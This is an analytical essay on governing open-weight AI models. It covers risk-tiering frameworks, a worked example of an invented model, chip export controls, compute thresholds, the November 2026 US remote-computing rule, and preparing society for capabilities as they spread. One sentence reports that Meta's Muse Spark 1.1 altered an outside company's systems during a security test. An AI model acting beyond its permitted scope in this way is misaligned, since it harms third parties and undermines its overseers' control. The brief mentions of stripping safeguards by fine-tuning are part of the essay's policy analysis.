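Several supporters of open weights accept that a developer should test each model before publishing it. Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test its model Inkling, and also fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models, so the company published the weights.

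This is a sensible test of marginal risk, but the risk it allows can grow over time. If every developer may release a model slightly riskier than those already available, each release raises the acceptable level of risk for the next. Tse and colleagues warn that these small increases can add up, and they ask developers to review the trend as well as the individual model.

Their November 2026 framework sets out four dimensions of risk for developers to consider. The first is the *deployment environment*, meaning where the model will run and who will supervise it. A closed developer can apply the same settings to everybody, while an open developer has to allow for use in a hospital, a bank or a criminal's home, under any country's laws.

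The developer then considers the *threat source*, which is whoever or whatever might cause the harm. This could be criminals, careless operators, faults in training or odd behaviour that appears after other people fine-tune the model. The next factor is the *enabling capability*, which is what the model can do without its safeguards. Testers look especially for bottleneck skills, whose absence currently prevents an attack. The last factor is *societal resilience*, which is how well people can withstand the harm and recover from it. Faster software repairs and compulsory checks on synthetic DNA orders would improve it.

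A model crosses the threshold when environment, threat source and capability together exceed what resilience can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula and ask for an overall judgement. Suppose, though, that the exposure were simply

exposure = E × T × C

where E stands for how permissive the environment is, T for the size of the threat and C for capability. If publishing a model doubled E × T, society could tolerate only half as much C. This is why the framework sets a lower threshold for open models: publication removes the developer's supervision and admits every kind of user at once.

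The result puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, and the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer limits or stages the release. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

### An invented model

Suppose a developer has built Heron, a model that fits on a gaming card and is unusually good at attacking home routers. The developer tests it on 40 known router flaws:

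| Dimension | Heron as a hosted service | Heron as a download |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | The developer screens every request | Any computer, offline and without filters |
| Threat source | Account holders, whom the developer can ban | Anyone, including people who download a version that others have stripped of safeguards |
| Enabling capability | Working attacks on 4 of 40 flaws, with safeguards on | Working attacks on 26 of 40 flaws, after hostile fine-tuning |
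| Societal resilience | Router makers need six months to repair the flaws | The same |

The best existing open model manages 10 of the 40 after the same fine-tuning, so Heron's marginal risk is not small. The developer could reasonably sell access to the hosted version, but the downloadable version belongs in the yellow zone at best, because attackers would have six months before the repairs were ready.

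So the developer first gives router makers access through an API. Six months later, the makers have fixed most of the flaws and sent the updates to customers automatically. Heron is as capable as before, but resilience has risen, and publishing the weights may now be acceptable. If Heron's special skill were designing viruses, six months would change very little and the weights should stay private. If it were as large as K3, fewer people could run it, which might justify an earlier release.

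The example also exposes a weakness in the framework of Tse and colleagues, which refers to the resilience of "the receiving society" even though published weights become available to every society at once. A developer that judges by well-prepared countries will publish too early for countries where people rarely update their routers. The framework also leaves out loss of control, where a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publication makes this worse.

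They also accept that developers with different tolerances for risk will judge the same model differently. That is a serious problem when one developer willing to take more risk can undo the caution of the rest.

### Tiers and timetables

Özcan and colleagues would give outsiders more influence over the decision. They want government AI safety institutes to lead work on common thresholds and testing methods, and they would let a model be only as open as its demonstrated safety justifies. Most models would stay open to everyone. Above the threshold, credentialed researchers could apply to download a model with clear scientific value, much as they apply for medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could use a *sandbox*, a controlled system that lets them work with the model without receiving its weights.

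Under this plan, router security researchers might get Heron before the public does. The sandbox is safer than a download, which can leak, but somebody has to pay for the sandbox and run it. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some future models may be too capable to release safely at any tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute have the opposite worry, that American companies publish too little. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026 and American ones for 36.5%. Gupta, Fuller and Speer blame this partly on American open releases being voluntary and irregular, so that customers can't plan around them.

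Under one proposal, American developers would get the exemption from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, developers who claimed the exemption would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed independent risk tests.

A release timetable would address one complaint about open weights, that a developer can stop publishing whenever it likes. But it can conflict with safety testing. If Heron failed its tests in September and its release was due in October, the developer would have to miss the date or publish something weaker, and the testers would be under pressure to find Heron safe. Gupta and colleagues admit that the target is narrow, because a model has to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to its maker's intellectual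 property.

American policy has so far imposed no such condition on open models. Tech Brew reported that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing models' cyber abilities before release covers only closed models. A writer for Tech Policy Press argues that excluding open models makes no sense. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the framework, a developer can avoid review by publishing a model's weights, which is the reverse of what Tse and colleagues recommend.

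## The case for controlling chips rather than models

American rules on models do not bind Chinese developers, and nobody can recall weights once they are published. Advocates of chip controls would therefore act earlier, by controlling the equipment needed to train a model.

### Why chips are easier to control than weights

Kimi K3's weights fit on one ordinary hard drive, and copying them costs almost nothing. The chips that train such a model cost tens of thousands of dollars each and fill large buildings, and a company that sells a chip no longer has it. Weights are like encryption software, which spread around the world in the 1990s despite American export controls. Chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, because a government that knows the publicly available physics still has to buy or build the machines, and inspectors can count them.

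Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues set out the general argument for controlling chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They claim that computing power is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and comes from an extremely concentrated supply chain (quoted in Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). A large data centre is detectable because it can draw as much electricity as a town. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse a buyer. The supply is concentrated because Nvidia designs most of the leading chips and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes them.

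Computing power is quantifiable because a simple product limits how much training a company can do:

operations ≈ chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, can do up to about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a developer achieves 40% of that rate, 3,250 H100s do about 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A regulator who knows how many chips a company has can therefore estimate the largest model it could have trained, without seeing the model.

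Unlike the other approaches, chip controls do not require officials to judge which weights are dangerous, and a clinic running a small model on a gaming card does not have to deal with them. Chip controls can also slow a government that trains its most dangerous model in secret. This is the case that worries Amodei most, and no testing rule would reach it.

Gomes, who teaches AI at a government school in Brazil, accepts the argument about chips but not every policy others base on it. He notes that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, so downloaded weights are one of the few ways other countries can build their own AI capacity. He thinks export controls are not enough on their own, because DeepSeek built R1 despite them. He would rather build checks into the chips and have an international body oversee them, much as the International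 Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear material.

### Five mechanisms

Chip controls affect different stages of a model's development. *Pretraining* builds the model's basic abilities and takes a great deal of computing power, while *post-training* refines how the model performs particular tasks and usually takes much less.

| Mechanism | What officials can observe | Who enforces it | What it slows |
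|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences for chips and chipmaking tools | Sales and shipments | The exporting government, with help from manufacturers | Building data centres and making rival chips |
| Licences for remote use of data centres | Who rents computing power, and how much | The exporting government, through chip suppliers and data-centre operators | Large pretraining runs on rented chips |
| Reports above a compute threshold | The developer's count of training operations | A national or EU regulator | Nothing directly; a report can trigger tests |
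| Checks built into chips | A chip's location or the size of its workload | Chip makers and whichever authority sets the rules | Training that breaks the rules |
| Treaty limits on clusters | The number and location of connected chips | Member governments and inspectors | All training above the limit |

### Export licences

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, decides which chips need a licence mainly by their *total processing performance* (TPP), the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800. The limit has been 4,800 since October 2023, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). A chip that scores only 1,600 also needs a licence if its performance is high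 enough relative to its area. This rule stops buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones.

Chipmaking tools matter because a country that has them can eventually make its own chips. In December 2024 BIS extended its controls on these tools and added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, BIS claims authority under such rules over a machine built entirely abroad if it is the product of American technology or software, and over most chipmaking tools that contain even one American chip.

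Chips are easier to count than files, but smugglers still evade the controls by getting some past customs. Gomes reports that by December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be more than 5,000 chips, and a single buyer who got them all could do 10²⁵ operations in under two months.

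In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also relaxed American export controls, moving licences for selling the H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. The H200 is as fast as the H100 and has more memory.

A shortage of chips can encourage a developer to publish its weights. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it had so little capacity to serve customers that the company joked about how slow the model was. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* points out that open weights let companies elsewhere, with better access to chips, run the model instead. Export controls may therefore have slowed the training of Chinese models while giving their makers another reason to release the weights, which counts against the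 controls as a way to limit spread.

### Reports above a threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and meet extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. Developers can estimate the total for themselves:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

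For a mixture of experts, the formula uses the activated parameters. Training a model with 100 billion activated parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. Training a 40-billion-parameter model, which can run on a gaming card, on the same text takes 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below it.

A larger gap, according to Gomes, is that stripping a model's safeguards by fine-tuning takes so little computing power that no plausible threshold would catch it. Thresholds help regulators find the few companies that train the largest models, but they are of little use for tracking what happens to the weights later.

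The threshold also goes out of date as developers learn to make smaller models more capable. In November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Even if the company exaggerates, a threshold that covers today's dangerous models will probably miss some future ones.

### Checks built into chips

A licence officer knows where the seller sent a chip but not where it is now. One proposal is for the chip to answer signed messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. Response times from several servers could show that a chip sold to a Dutch company is not in Shenzhen, but not who is using it.

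Other designs would check the workload. FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees), which Gomes favours, adds a second processor to an AI chip and seals both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor measures the chip's work and can block it if it breaks a rule. Many such chips could combine their records into a single proof, for instance that a company trained a model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, without revealing the data or the model's design. Several governments could update the rules by agreement, so no single country would have to control them.

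Gomes suggests starting with three requirements. Chips would keep a signed log of large training runs. The most capable models would run only on approved hardware, which would prevent unauthorised copies. Chips would also check in regularly with an authority and lose some of their abilities if they failed to. A chip on a military base without internet access could use a licence that expires unless someone renews it in person.

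The second of these rules would severely restrict weights, although he presents the rules as an alternative to doing so. If K3 could run only on approved hardware, people could still download the file, but most could not use it. For the strongest models, his proposal is therefore closer to containment than he suggests.

Much of the technology is also unfinished. Most secure enclaves, protected areas that can prove which program they are running, work on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. Gomes cites tests in which graphics chips ran DeepSeek models 12 times as fast as ordinary processors on average. New checks would mostly be built into new chips, so old chips would run without them for years. Gomes answers that the treaty to protect the ozone layer also let people keep old equipment for a time while it set rules for new production. But AI chips are a strategic asset, unlike the CFCs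 that treaty restricted, and a government that expects to lose access to unchecked chips has a strong reason to stockpile them.

### Treaty limits on clusters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, proposes much stricter controls. Its draft international agreement of November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing the agreement.

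At 40% of peak speed, sixteen H100s need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore do a small training run but would need years to break the ban. The chip limit would also affect who could run large models. The 16 H200s in the K3 deployment report have about the same computing power as 16 H100s, so that system is at the limit, and adding one more chip would exceed it.

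MIRI's proposed limits would block far more than dangerous releases. K3 activates 104 billion parameters, so training it on 1.6 trillion tokens would reach the threshold for the ban, and leading developers now use many times that much text. Because better methods can achieve the same result with less computing, the draft also restricts some research on training. Those restrictions are much harder to verify than limits on a building full of chips, since a researcher can work on an algorithm with a laptop. No government has adopted the plan, and it would require the two leading AI powers to give up the technology they are competing to build.

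### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 has a narrower purpose, which is to make it harder for companies from China and other restricted countries to train advanced models on American chips, according to its summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Companies in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them elsewhere. As a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The rule also formally removes an earlier control on exporting model weights, which BIS had never enforced.

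A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre provides a restricted company with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of remote computing. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit also applies after delivery. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, its operator must get a licence first.

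A developer that stayed just under the limit and ran its chips at 40% of peak speed would need about 13 months to do 10²⁵ operations. It could still fine-tune models or serve a moderate number of customers without a licence. Renting 700 chips at each of five sites for one training run would not get around the limit, because the rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes these as sites whose networks let them operate as a single pool.

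BIS also tried to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power through intermediaries. It requires a licence when a data centre's customer from an unrestricted country is training models for a Chinese company or supplying them to one. The chip supplier must ask how the data centre checks its customers, and if the data centre will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt if the company files a report.

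A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS considers these countries likely routes for diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they report their shipments every month. According to Holland & Knight, shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless every party has prior approval.

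Enforcing the rule depends heavily on private companies. Customs officers can count the servers in a shipment, but only the data centre's operator knows who logs in to them, and a dishonest operator can lie. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and it had asked Congress for a law on remote access (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A foreign operator challenging the rule could cite that earlier advice.

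The rule does not ban remote access outright. According to VOA (2026), BIS said in guidance of 1 December that some operators already providing covered services must have permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and that it would decide each request individually. That deadline is 90 days after the rule took effect. Nobody can tell how strict the rule will be until BIS begins to grant or refuse these requests.

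### The reported delays

Reuters reported in late November that two Chinese developers expected delays, in an article that appeared as The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its evidence comes largely from people it does not name, and the most striking claims are about the future:

| Claim | Status in late November 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
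| Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5 | Already happened | Two unnamed people |
| Safeguards against distillation helped cause that delay | Explanation of a past event | One unnamed person |
| The chip rule could push GLM-5.5 into early 2027 or later | Forecast | One unnamed person |
| Moonshot AI's major releases could come 12 months or more apart, instead of six | Forecast, if it loses all overseas computing | One unnamed person |
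| Kimi K4 could slip to around mid-2027 | Forecast | The same person |

The chip rule had been in force for only about a week, so it is unlikely to explain why GLM-5.5 was late. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation take effect faster than limits on remote computing, because they hamper post-training. Limits on remote computing mainly affect the long pretraining runs needed for a new flagship model.

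Moonshot AI is especially exposed because it rents the computing power for its training and prefers overseas providers. According to The Information, it has already abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Reuters' sources say it has stepped up its search for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Using European providers would not easily avoid the rule, which applies worldwide. The forecast of a 12-month gap assumes the worst case, in which Moonshot AI loses all its overseas computing power, and a company hoping for a licence may have a reason to emphasise the rule's harm to Washington.

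Both companies publish their weights, so a delay would also postpone powerful open models. But the rule applies based on where a developer has its headquarters, regardless of what its model can do. It would slow a harmless Chinese model as much as a dangerous one, while an American company could train and publish an equally capable model without this licence. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after weights become public, but "only at the right chokepoints". The November rule affects the development of the next model but not copies of K3.

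### The charge that controls only delay

The case for chip controls is that a delay gives other people time to act. Supporters can therefore accept much of the critics' claim that the controls merely postpone what they are meant to prevent. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, describes the December 2024 controls as "aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI".

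In the option-value example, the invented developer did better to publish when its rival was six months behind. If chip controls held the rival back for another nine months, testing would be worth about $312 million, slightly more than its $300 million cost, so the developer should wait. If nobody uses the extra months to test models or repair software, the same harm arrives later.

Supporters can also argue that the effects of a chip shortage may grow over time. Developers have generally used more computing power for each new generation of models, so a company with a fixed stock of chips falls further behind unless it becomes more efficient. Controls can also be useful without stopping everyone. Gomes compares hardware checks to door locks, which fail against some burglars but still make burglary harder.

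The more serious objection is that each use of the controls may weaken the next by giving China more reason to build its own chips. Replacing American chips has been difficult so far. In August 2025 DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). But Z.AI and DeepSeek have kept working with Huawei on training systems, and Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, while China's AI industry gradually becomes less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. He would judge the industry's progress by how well models perform when Chinese companies train them entirely on Chinese chips.

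## The case for preparing for spread instead of trying to prevent it

Chip controls can delay a dangerous model, but the delay helps only if somebody uses it. Advocates of preparation expect that many others will eventually be able to afford to train whatever one company can, even if the first company never publishes its weights. They would therefore use the delay to repair software, check orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment, instead of trying to keep the capability scarce permanently.

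In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Toner argues that AI is developing this way, though nuclear technology has not. A government that wants to know who has the world's best model can watch the few companies with the largest clusters, but if it wants to stop terrorists from getting expert help with smallpox, it has to watch everyone who can reach that level of AI capability, and there are more of them every year.

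### Why a capability gets cheaper

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. In 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a general model of such falls around what they call *compute efficiency*, which is how much performance a developer gets for the money it spends on computing power for training. It has two parts:

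operations = f(dollars), performance = g(operations)

The first function, f, depends on the price of hardware, and the second, g, on the quality of the algorithms. From 2006 to 2021, the number of operations a dollar could buy on AI chips doubled about every two years, which is a factor of 1.4 a year. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the operations needed for the ImageNet task every nine months, which is a factor of 2.5 a year. Together, these rates cut the cost of the same result by a factor of about 3.6 each year.

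Rising efficiency has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that every developer, including the leader, can get higher performance from a given budget.

Suppose efficiency triples every year, and a company has just spent $100 million on training a model. After t years, someone else can match that model for

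$100 million ÷ 3ᵗ

After four years the cost is $100 million ÷ 81, or about $1.2 million, which a start-up or a large university could afford. The company's original budget now buys 81 times as much *effective computing*, measured by what the same training would have needed with the old chips and methods. Returns to extra computing usually diminish, so the company's new model won't be 81 times better, but the company is still ahead. By the time a smaller firm reaches one dangerous capability, the company may have reached a more dangerous one.

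Leaders also spend more each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. A leader that raised its training budget at that rate would have over 3,000 times its original effective computing after four years, while the price of matching its first model would still have fallen to $1.2 million. Leaders can therefore widen their lead at the frontier even as older capabilities spread rapidly.

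### How fast the price falls

Tripling is a cautious assumption. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that hardware improvements alone multiply the computing a dollar buys by 1.5 each year, so algorithms would only have to double in efficiency each year for the total to triple. Most published estimates of algorithmic progress are higher, though they vary widely and do not all measure the same thing.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a rate equivalent to 2.5 times a year. He focuses mainly on the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance, which matters for a criminal who already has the weights but is a poor guide to the cost of training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, studied training. They measured how much capability Meta's Llama models gained from extra computing, and attributed the remaining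 improvement across the industry to better methods. Their central estimate is 6 times a year, but estimates from three Llama families range from 1 to 50.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes closest to measuring the access effect, because it estimates how quickly the computing needed to match an existing model falls. Its estimate is a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the results for different levels of capability are combined. It forecasts a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

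The choice of rate makes years of difference:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost of matching a $100 million model after four years | Time until $100,000 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | $2.6 million | 7.5 years |
| 3 times | $1.2 million | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | $77,000 | 3.9 years |
| 10 times | $10,000 | 3 years |
| 20 times | $625 | 2.3 years |
| 60 times | $8 | 1.7 years |

The $8 figure is not credible, because estimates like MIRI's rest on only a few models at each level of capability. Epoch AI gives an example of how far off such estimates can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth as much computing to train. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in efficiency in a month, or more than 200 million-fold in a year.

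Small developers may also benefit less than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the measured progress to a few inventions that help more as training runs grow. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If that pattern holds at today's scale, part of the measured gain comes from the leaders' growing budgets and would not reach someone with $100,000. The access effect would then be slower than the headline rates suggest.

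The rate could also change. Tadepalli studies whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips or people. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations, though he warns that this figure is not a probability. A defence that takes five years to build would be of little use if progress accelerated in this way.

Even under the middle estimates, compute thresholds would go out of date quickly. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that controlling AI through computing power would probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

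### What the model leaves out

New methods don't reach everyone equally, though Pilz and colleagues assume they do. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023, so a follower may have to rediscover a method before saving money with it. Training a large model also takes skilled engineers and good data. These obstacles slow the access effect, so someone with $1.2 million in year four may well fail to match the original model.

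Other omissions work in the opposite direction. In the model, people can use only what they train themselves, but someone who downloads or steals the weights pays nothing for training and doesn't need to wait four years. Distillation also greatly reduces the computing needed to imitate an existing model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it was trained to imitate, with about 3% of that model's training computing. Somebody still had to train the larger model first, so distillation doesn't similarly reduce the computing needed to advance the frontier.

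Some small, specialised tools are another exception to the claim that the biggest spenders encounter each danger first. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. A modest laboratory could build such a tool before any leading company had seen the danger. The claim is probably still right for general-purpose models.

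### Using the interval

If leading developers discover a danger first, they can warn everyone else. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or careless people the *critical period*. They want governments to require leading developers to test for such capabilities and share their findings. They also suggest that these developers use their stronger models to build defences, as Anthropic later did with Project Glasswing.

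Toner calls the interval an *adaptation buffer*. In her account, it can start before any model has the capability, once people can clearly foresee it, and it ends when the capability is widely available. Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back open releases for a while, which she supports as a limited measure. Researchers can lengthen it by forecasting better, for instance by running trials that measure how much a model helps novices with laboratory work. If forecasters foresee a dangerous capability six months before the first model has it, and it takes another year to spread, defenders have 18 months to prepare. By 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so.

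Toner distinguishes preparing for spread from using good AI to defeat bad AI. Many of her examples need no AI, such as training power company staff, planning how to recover from a large cyberattack, or building factories that can quickly make a new vaccine.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way to sort such measures. They trace a harm from the development of a capability through its spread and use to the first damage and the wider impact. Testing rules and withheld weights act on the first two steps. *Adaptation* takes the capability and its spread as given and acts on the rest. For an attack on a power grid, it might look like this:

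| Kind of adaptation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes the harmful use harder or more costly | Watching for intruders in critical networks; agreements to prosecute attackers abroad |
| Defence | Makes an attempt less likely to cause damage | Finding and patching flaws with AI |
| Remedy | Limits the impact of damage that does occur | Backup power for hospitals; practice in restarting the grid |

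Countries respond to climate change both by cutting emissions and by adapting to it, for example by building sea walls. Bernardi and colleagues likewise present adaptation to AI as a complement to controls on models. They also see it as a way to get more of the benefits, because if society can cope with a model with knowledge of virology, students and doctors can use it.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, put it in place and check whether it worked. *Resilience* is a society's capacity to keep doing this. Putting the response in place is often the slowest step. Governments took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues blame such delays on poor communication, weak institutions and the difficulty of coordinating between countries, and rapid progress in AI does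 not reduce any of these obstacles.

### Software patches

The case for preparation is strongest for software, because a company can write one repair and send it to every customer over the internet. Writing the repair can still be a bottleneck. During Project Glasswing, Mozilla's team fixed the flaws that AI found in Firefox, but some open-source maintainers could not keep up.

After a patch is released, someone still has to install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry worm used the flaw to disable more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals, because their owners had not installed the patch or were running versions of Windows too old to receive it. Large organisations are still slow to install patches. In its 2024 report on data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon looked at the US government's list of flaws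 that attackers were already using, and found that these organisations took about 55 days to fix half of them. About 8% were still open after a year.

At that pace, a one-year buffer would protect most systems but leave roughly one in twelve of these flaws open to anyone with a newly cheap model. That is much better than no warning, but attackers can search for the systems that are still exposed. Some of those systems are important, since a hospital scanner or a water pump controller may run the same software for 15 years.

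Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are more optimistic in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point to *fuzzers*, programs that feed software large numbers of unusual inputs until it fails. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. But they became mainly a tool for defenders, who know their own systems better and can test them more thoroughly.

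The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a skilled person still has to turn the crash a fuzzer finds into an attack, whereas the strongest models of 2026 can write the attack too. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a rough transition and note that teenagers brought down major websites in the early years of the internet. They want governments to pay for testing at schools, hospitals, power companies and small public agencies, which can't do it alone.

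### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wants to make a virus from its published genetic sequence needs the DNA, and most laboratories order DNA from specialist companies. These companies can screen orders by comparing each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Bernardi and colleagues classify this screening as avoidance. The screening works whether the customer got the idea from a closed model, a downloaded one or a textbook.

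Buyers can get around the screening of DNA orders. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, promise to screen orders, and the group has long claimed that its members account for about 80% of the world's capacity. But a buyer with bad intentions can go to a supplier outside the group, and screening can miss dangerous orders. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at MIT placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. Laboratories can also buy desktop machines that make short stretches of DNA, which leaves no order for a supplier to check.

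Screening rules have advanced much more slowly than AI. The US government issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010. In October 2023, President Biden ordered officials to require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, and Toner recommended rules of this kind. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In May he told officials to revise the screening framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. That summer, there was still no federal law requiring every American supplier to screen.

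This is discouraging, because screening should be easier to organise than patching. The technology exists, and only a few dozen companies have to act, compared with millions of computer owners. Kapoor and Narayanan, who also favour better screening, argue plausibly that the delay occurs because preparation requires legislators, agencies, companies and local authorities to work together, and the US government is bad at arranging that. Restricting a few AI companies is politically easier, since the president can often do it alone. They recommend improving ordinary policymaking, which is sensible but hard to complete within an adaptation buffer.

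### Harms without an adequate defence

Some capabilities favour the attacker so strongly that a better model may not help the defender. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with one protein model, for which even a much stronger model might not find a cure. Amodei gives the similar example of a pandemic virus, against which a defence could take years.

The more groups try to cause harm, the more likely it is that at least one succeeds. To use invented numbers, if screening stops nine attempts out of ten and ten groups try, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%. A second barrier that stops nine out of ten of those who remain, such as control of laboratory equipment, cuts the chance to about 10%. This argument for many overlapping defences holds only if the barriers fail independently, and a model that helps people past one might help them past the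 other. A 10% chance of one success would be an excellent result for fraud, but might still be intolerable for a pandemic that could kill millions.

Toner accepts much of this objection. If several new threats arrive within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". She also limits her argument to misuse by people. She has less faith in the strategy for handling machines more capable than humans, because societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to such machines. Bernardi and colleagues, by contrast, apply their scheme to a gradual loss of control. Their measures include limits on automated decisions and human approval for the most serious ones, which depend on people still being able to overrule the machine.

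Kapoor and Narayanan reply that permanent restriction would fail too, and with worse consequences. As models became cheaper, a government enforcing it would have to restrict open weights, then hosted access and perhaps publication of research. A breakthrough that made training much cheaper could still defeat all the restrictions at once, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared. This is a strong argument against relying on restriction alone, but a weaker one against a delay of a year or two for the few capabilities that nobody can yet defend against. Toner supports roughly this kind of delay.

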